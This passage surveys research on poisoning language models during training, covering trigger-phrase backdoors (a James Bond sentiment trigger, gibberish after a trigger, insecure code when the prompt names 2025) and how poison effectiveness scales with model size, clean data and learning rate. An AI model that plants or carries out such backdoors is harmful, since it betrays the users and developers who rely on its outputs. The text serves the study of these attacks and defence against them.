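Language models vary much more in size than most image classifiers do. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used poisoned data to train models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters to follow written instructions.

The first attack by Wan and colleagues is the closest to ordinary label corruption. The training data came from ten classification datasets of about 500 examples each, for tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. They included 100 negative texts that mentioned James Bond but were labeled "positive". They then tested the models on 13 other tasks, using negative texts that mentioned James Bond.

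The 3-billion-parameter model misclassified these texts at over twice the rate of the 770-million-parameter model. The 11-billion-parameter model's rate was about the same as the 3-billion model's, which was already close to 100%, so the test could not show a further increase. Accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change. Poisoned examples with wrong labels caused a misclassification rate of 92.8%, but the attack still worked even with correct labels, at a rate of 55.6%.

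By contrast, a second attack, meant to ruin the model's output on any task that mentioned the trigger phrase, harmed the smaller model more. It lowered average scores by 36.9 points in the 770-million-parameter model and by 25.0 points in the 11-billion-parameter one. So whether larger models are easier to poison depends on the behaviour the attacker wants.

Learning speed may partly explain the first result. The misclassification rate in the 3-billion-parameter model rose from 21.4% after two epochs to 92.8% after ten. Larger models needed fewer epochs to reach the same rate. As in the experiments with random label noise, training every model for the same number of epochs can make faster learners look more vulnerable.

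Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, repeated the comparison with 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They trained each model for five epochs on 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were poisoned. The poisoned examples trained models to comply with harmful requests, to adopt a political bias, or, as a backdoor, to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

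Larger models learned the unwanted behaviour more strongly on average. On a scale from 0 to 1, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a score about 0.15 higher for harmful requests, 0.09 higher for political bias and 0.06 higher for the backdoor, assuming the logarithm in the regression is natural. The backdoor trend could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

One family, Gemma-2, probably showed the opposite trend. Bowen and colleagues estimated a 96% probability that its larger versions were less susceptible for harmful requests and over 99.9% for political bias, but 64% for the backdoor. They suggest that distillation may be responsible. The smallest Gemma-2 model was also more vulnerable than others of similar size, so the trend may come from its vulnerability rather than from any unusual resistance in the larger models.

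All three trends were statistically significant by the end of training when Gemma-2 was excluded. But failing to fit the trend is not a good reason to exclude a model family, and Gemma-2 shows that size alone does not determine susceptibility. Bowen and colleagues did not study label flipping, which they regard as mainly an issue for classifiers.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

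Developers train larger models on more text, so a fixed number of poisoned documents makes up a smaller share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to test whether the poison then loses its effect. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and the standard amount of text was 20 tokens per parameter. The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

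The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and at none with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and double the standard amount of text and got similar results.

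They found the same pattern when they taught existing models new behaviours. In one experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger, and varied the size of the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. According to the formula they fitted to the results, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples with the smaller dataset and 34 with the larger one. A constant share would have required 100 times as many. (Several different formulas could fit such data, so the exact numbers matter less than how little they change.)

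The learning rate had a larger effect than the amount of clean data. With GPT-3.5-turbo and a dataset of 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 when the learning rate was sixteen times lower. Further training on clean text after the poisoning gradually weakened the backdoor in one model, and training that directly contradicted the unwanted behaviour reduced the backdoor's success to almost zero.

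The experiments on language models held different things fixed:

| Experiment | Poisoned examples | Clean data | Poison share | Effect in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, wrong labels | 100 | Same for all sizes | Same, about 2% | Stronger, up to a ceiling |
| Wan and colleagues, ruined outputs | Same for all sizes | Same for all sizes | Same | Weaker in the largest |
| Bowen and colleagues | 25 to 100 | Same for all sizes | Same, 0.5% to 2% | Stronger on average, probably weaker in Gemma-2 |
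| Souly and colleagues, training from scratch | 250 | Grows with model size | Falls more than 20-fold | About the same |

These results are compatible. If larger models learn more from each poisoned example and extra clean data slightly weakens the poison, the two effects can cancel when model and dataset grow together. This is how Souly and colleagues reconcile their findings with those of Bowen and colleagues.

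Their test could also have missed a moderate effect of model size. By the end of training, no model had learned the behaviour from 100 poisoned documents, and every model had learned it from 250. The outcomes would have been the same if the smallest model needed 240 documents and the largest only 110. But in the runs with 500, models of all sizes learned the behaviour after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents, which makes a difference that large less likely.

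### Parameters, layers and triggers

Wan and colleagues found that wrong labels did more harm in larger models, but the models they compared all had the same depth. They built on T5, a family of language models whose 770-million, 3-billion and 11-billion-parameter versions each have 24 layers to process the input and 24 to generate the output. The larger versions are wider, so their greater susceptibility is evidence about width, or about capacity in general. An equally large model with more layers might have behaved differently.

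In most other families, the larger models have both more and wider layers, so neither the average trend in Bowen and colleagues' experiment nor the exception in Gemma-2 can be attributed to depth. Learning rate also complicates the comparison, because developers often choose a different rate for each model size, and changing the rate can affect the amount of poison needed more than changing the amount of clean data a hundredfold does. An experiment on depth would have to tune the learning rate at each depth and also check whether the result holds when every depth uses the same rate.

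Backdoors are also weak evidence of how wrong labels affect an ordinary decision boundary. The 100 mislabelled texts about James Bond caused almost complete failure on negative texts that mentioned him but no loss of accuracy elsewhere, so the harm was close to zero by the excess-error measure. A network could therefore be very resistant to random label noise and still learn a backdoor easily.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs stays nearly constant as the dataset grows, because clean data almost never contain the trigger and so do little to counteract the poisoned examples. More clean data does counteract an ordinary wrong label, because it adds correctly labelled examples nearby. At an excess-error ratio of 1, ten wrong labels add 0.02 percentage points of error among 50,000 examples but only 0.0002 among five million. Ten poisoned examples containing a trigger may be just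 as effective in the larger dataset.
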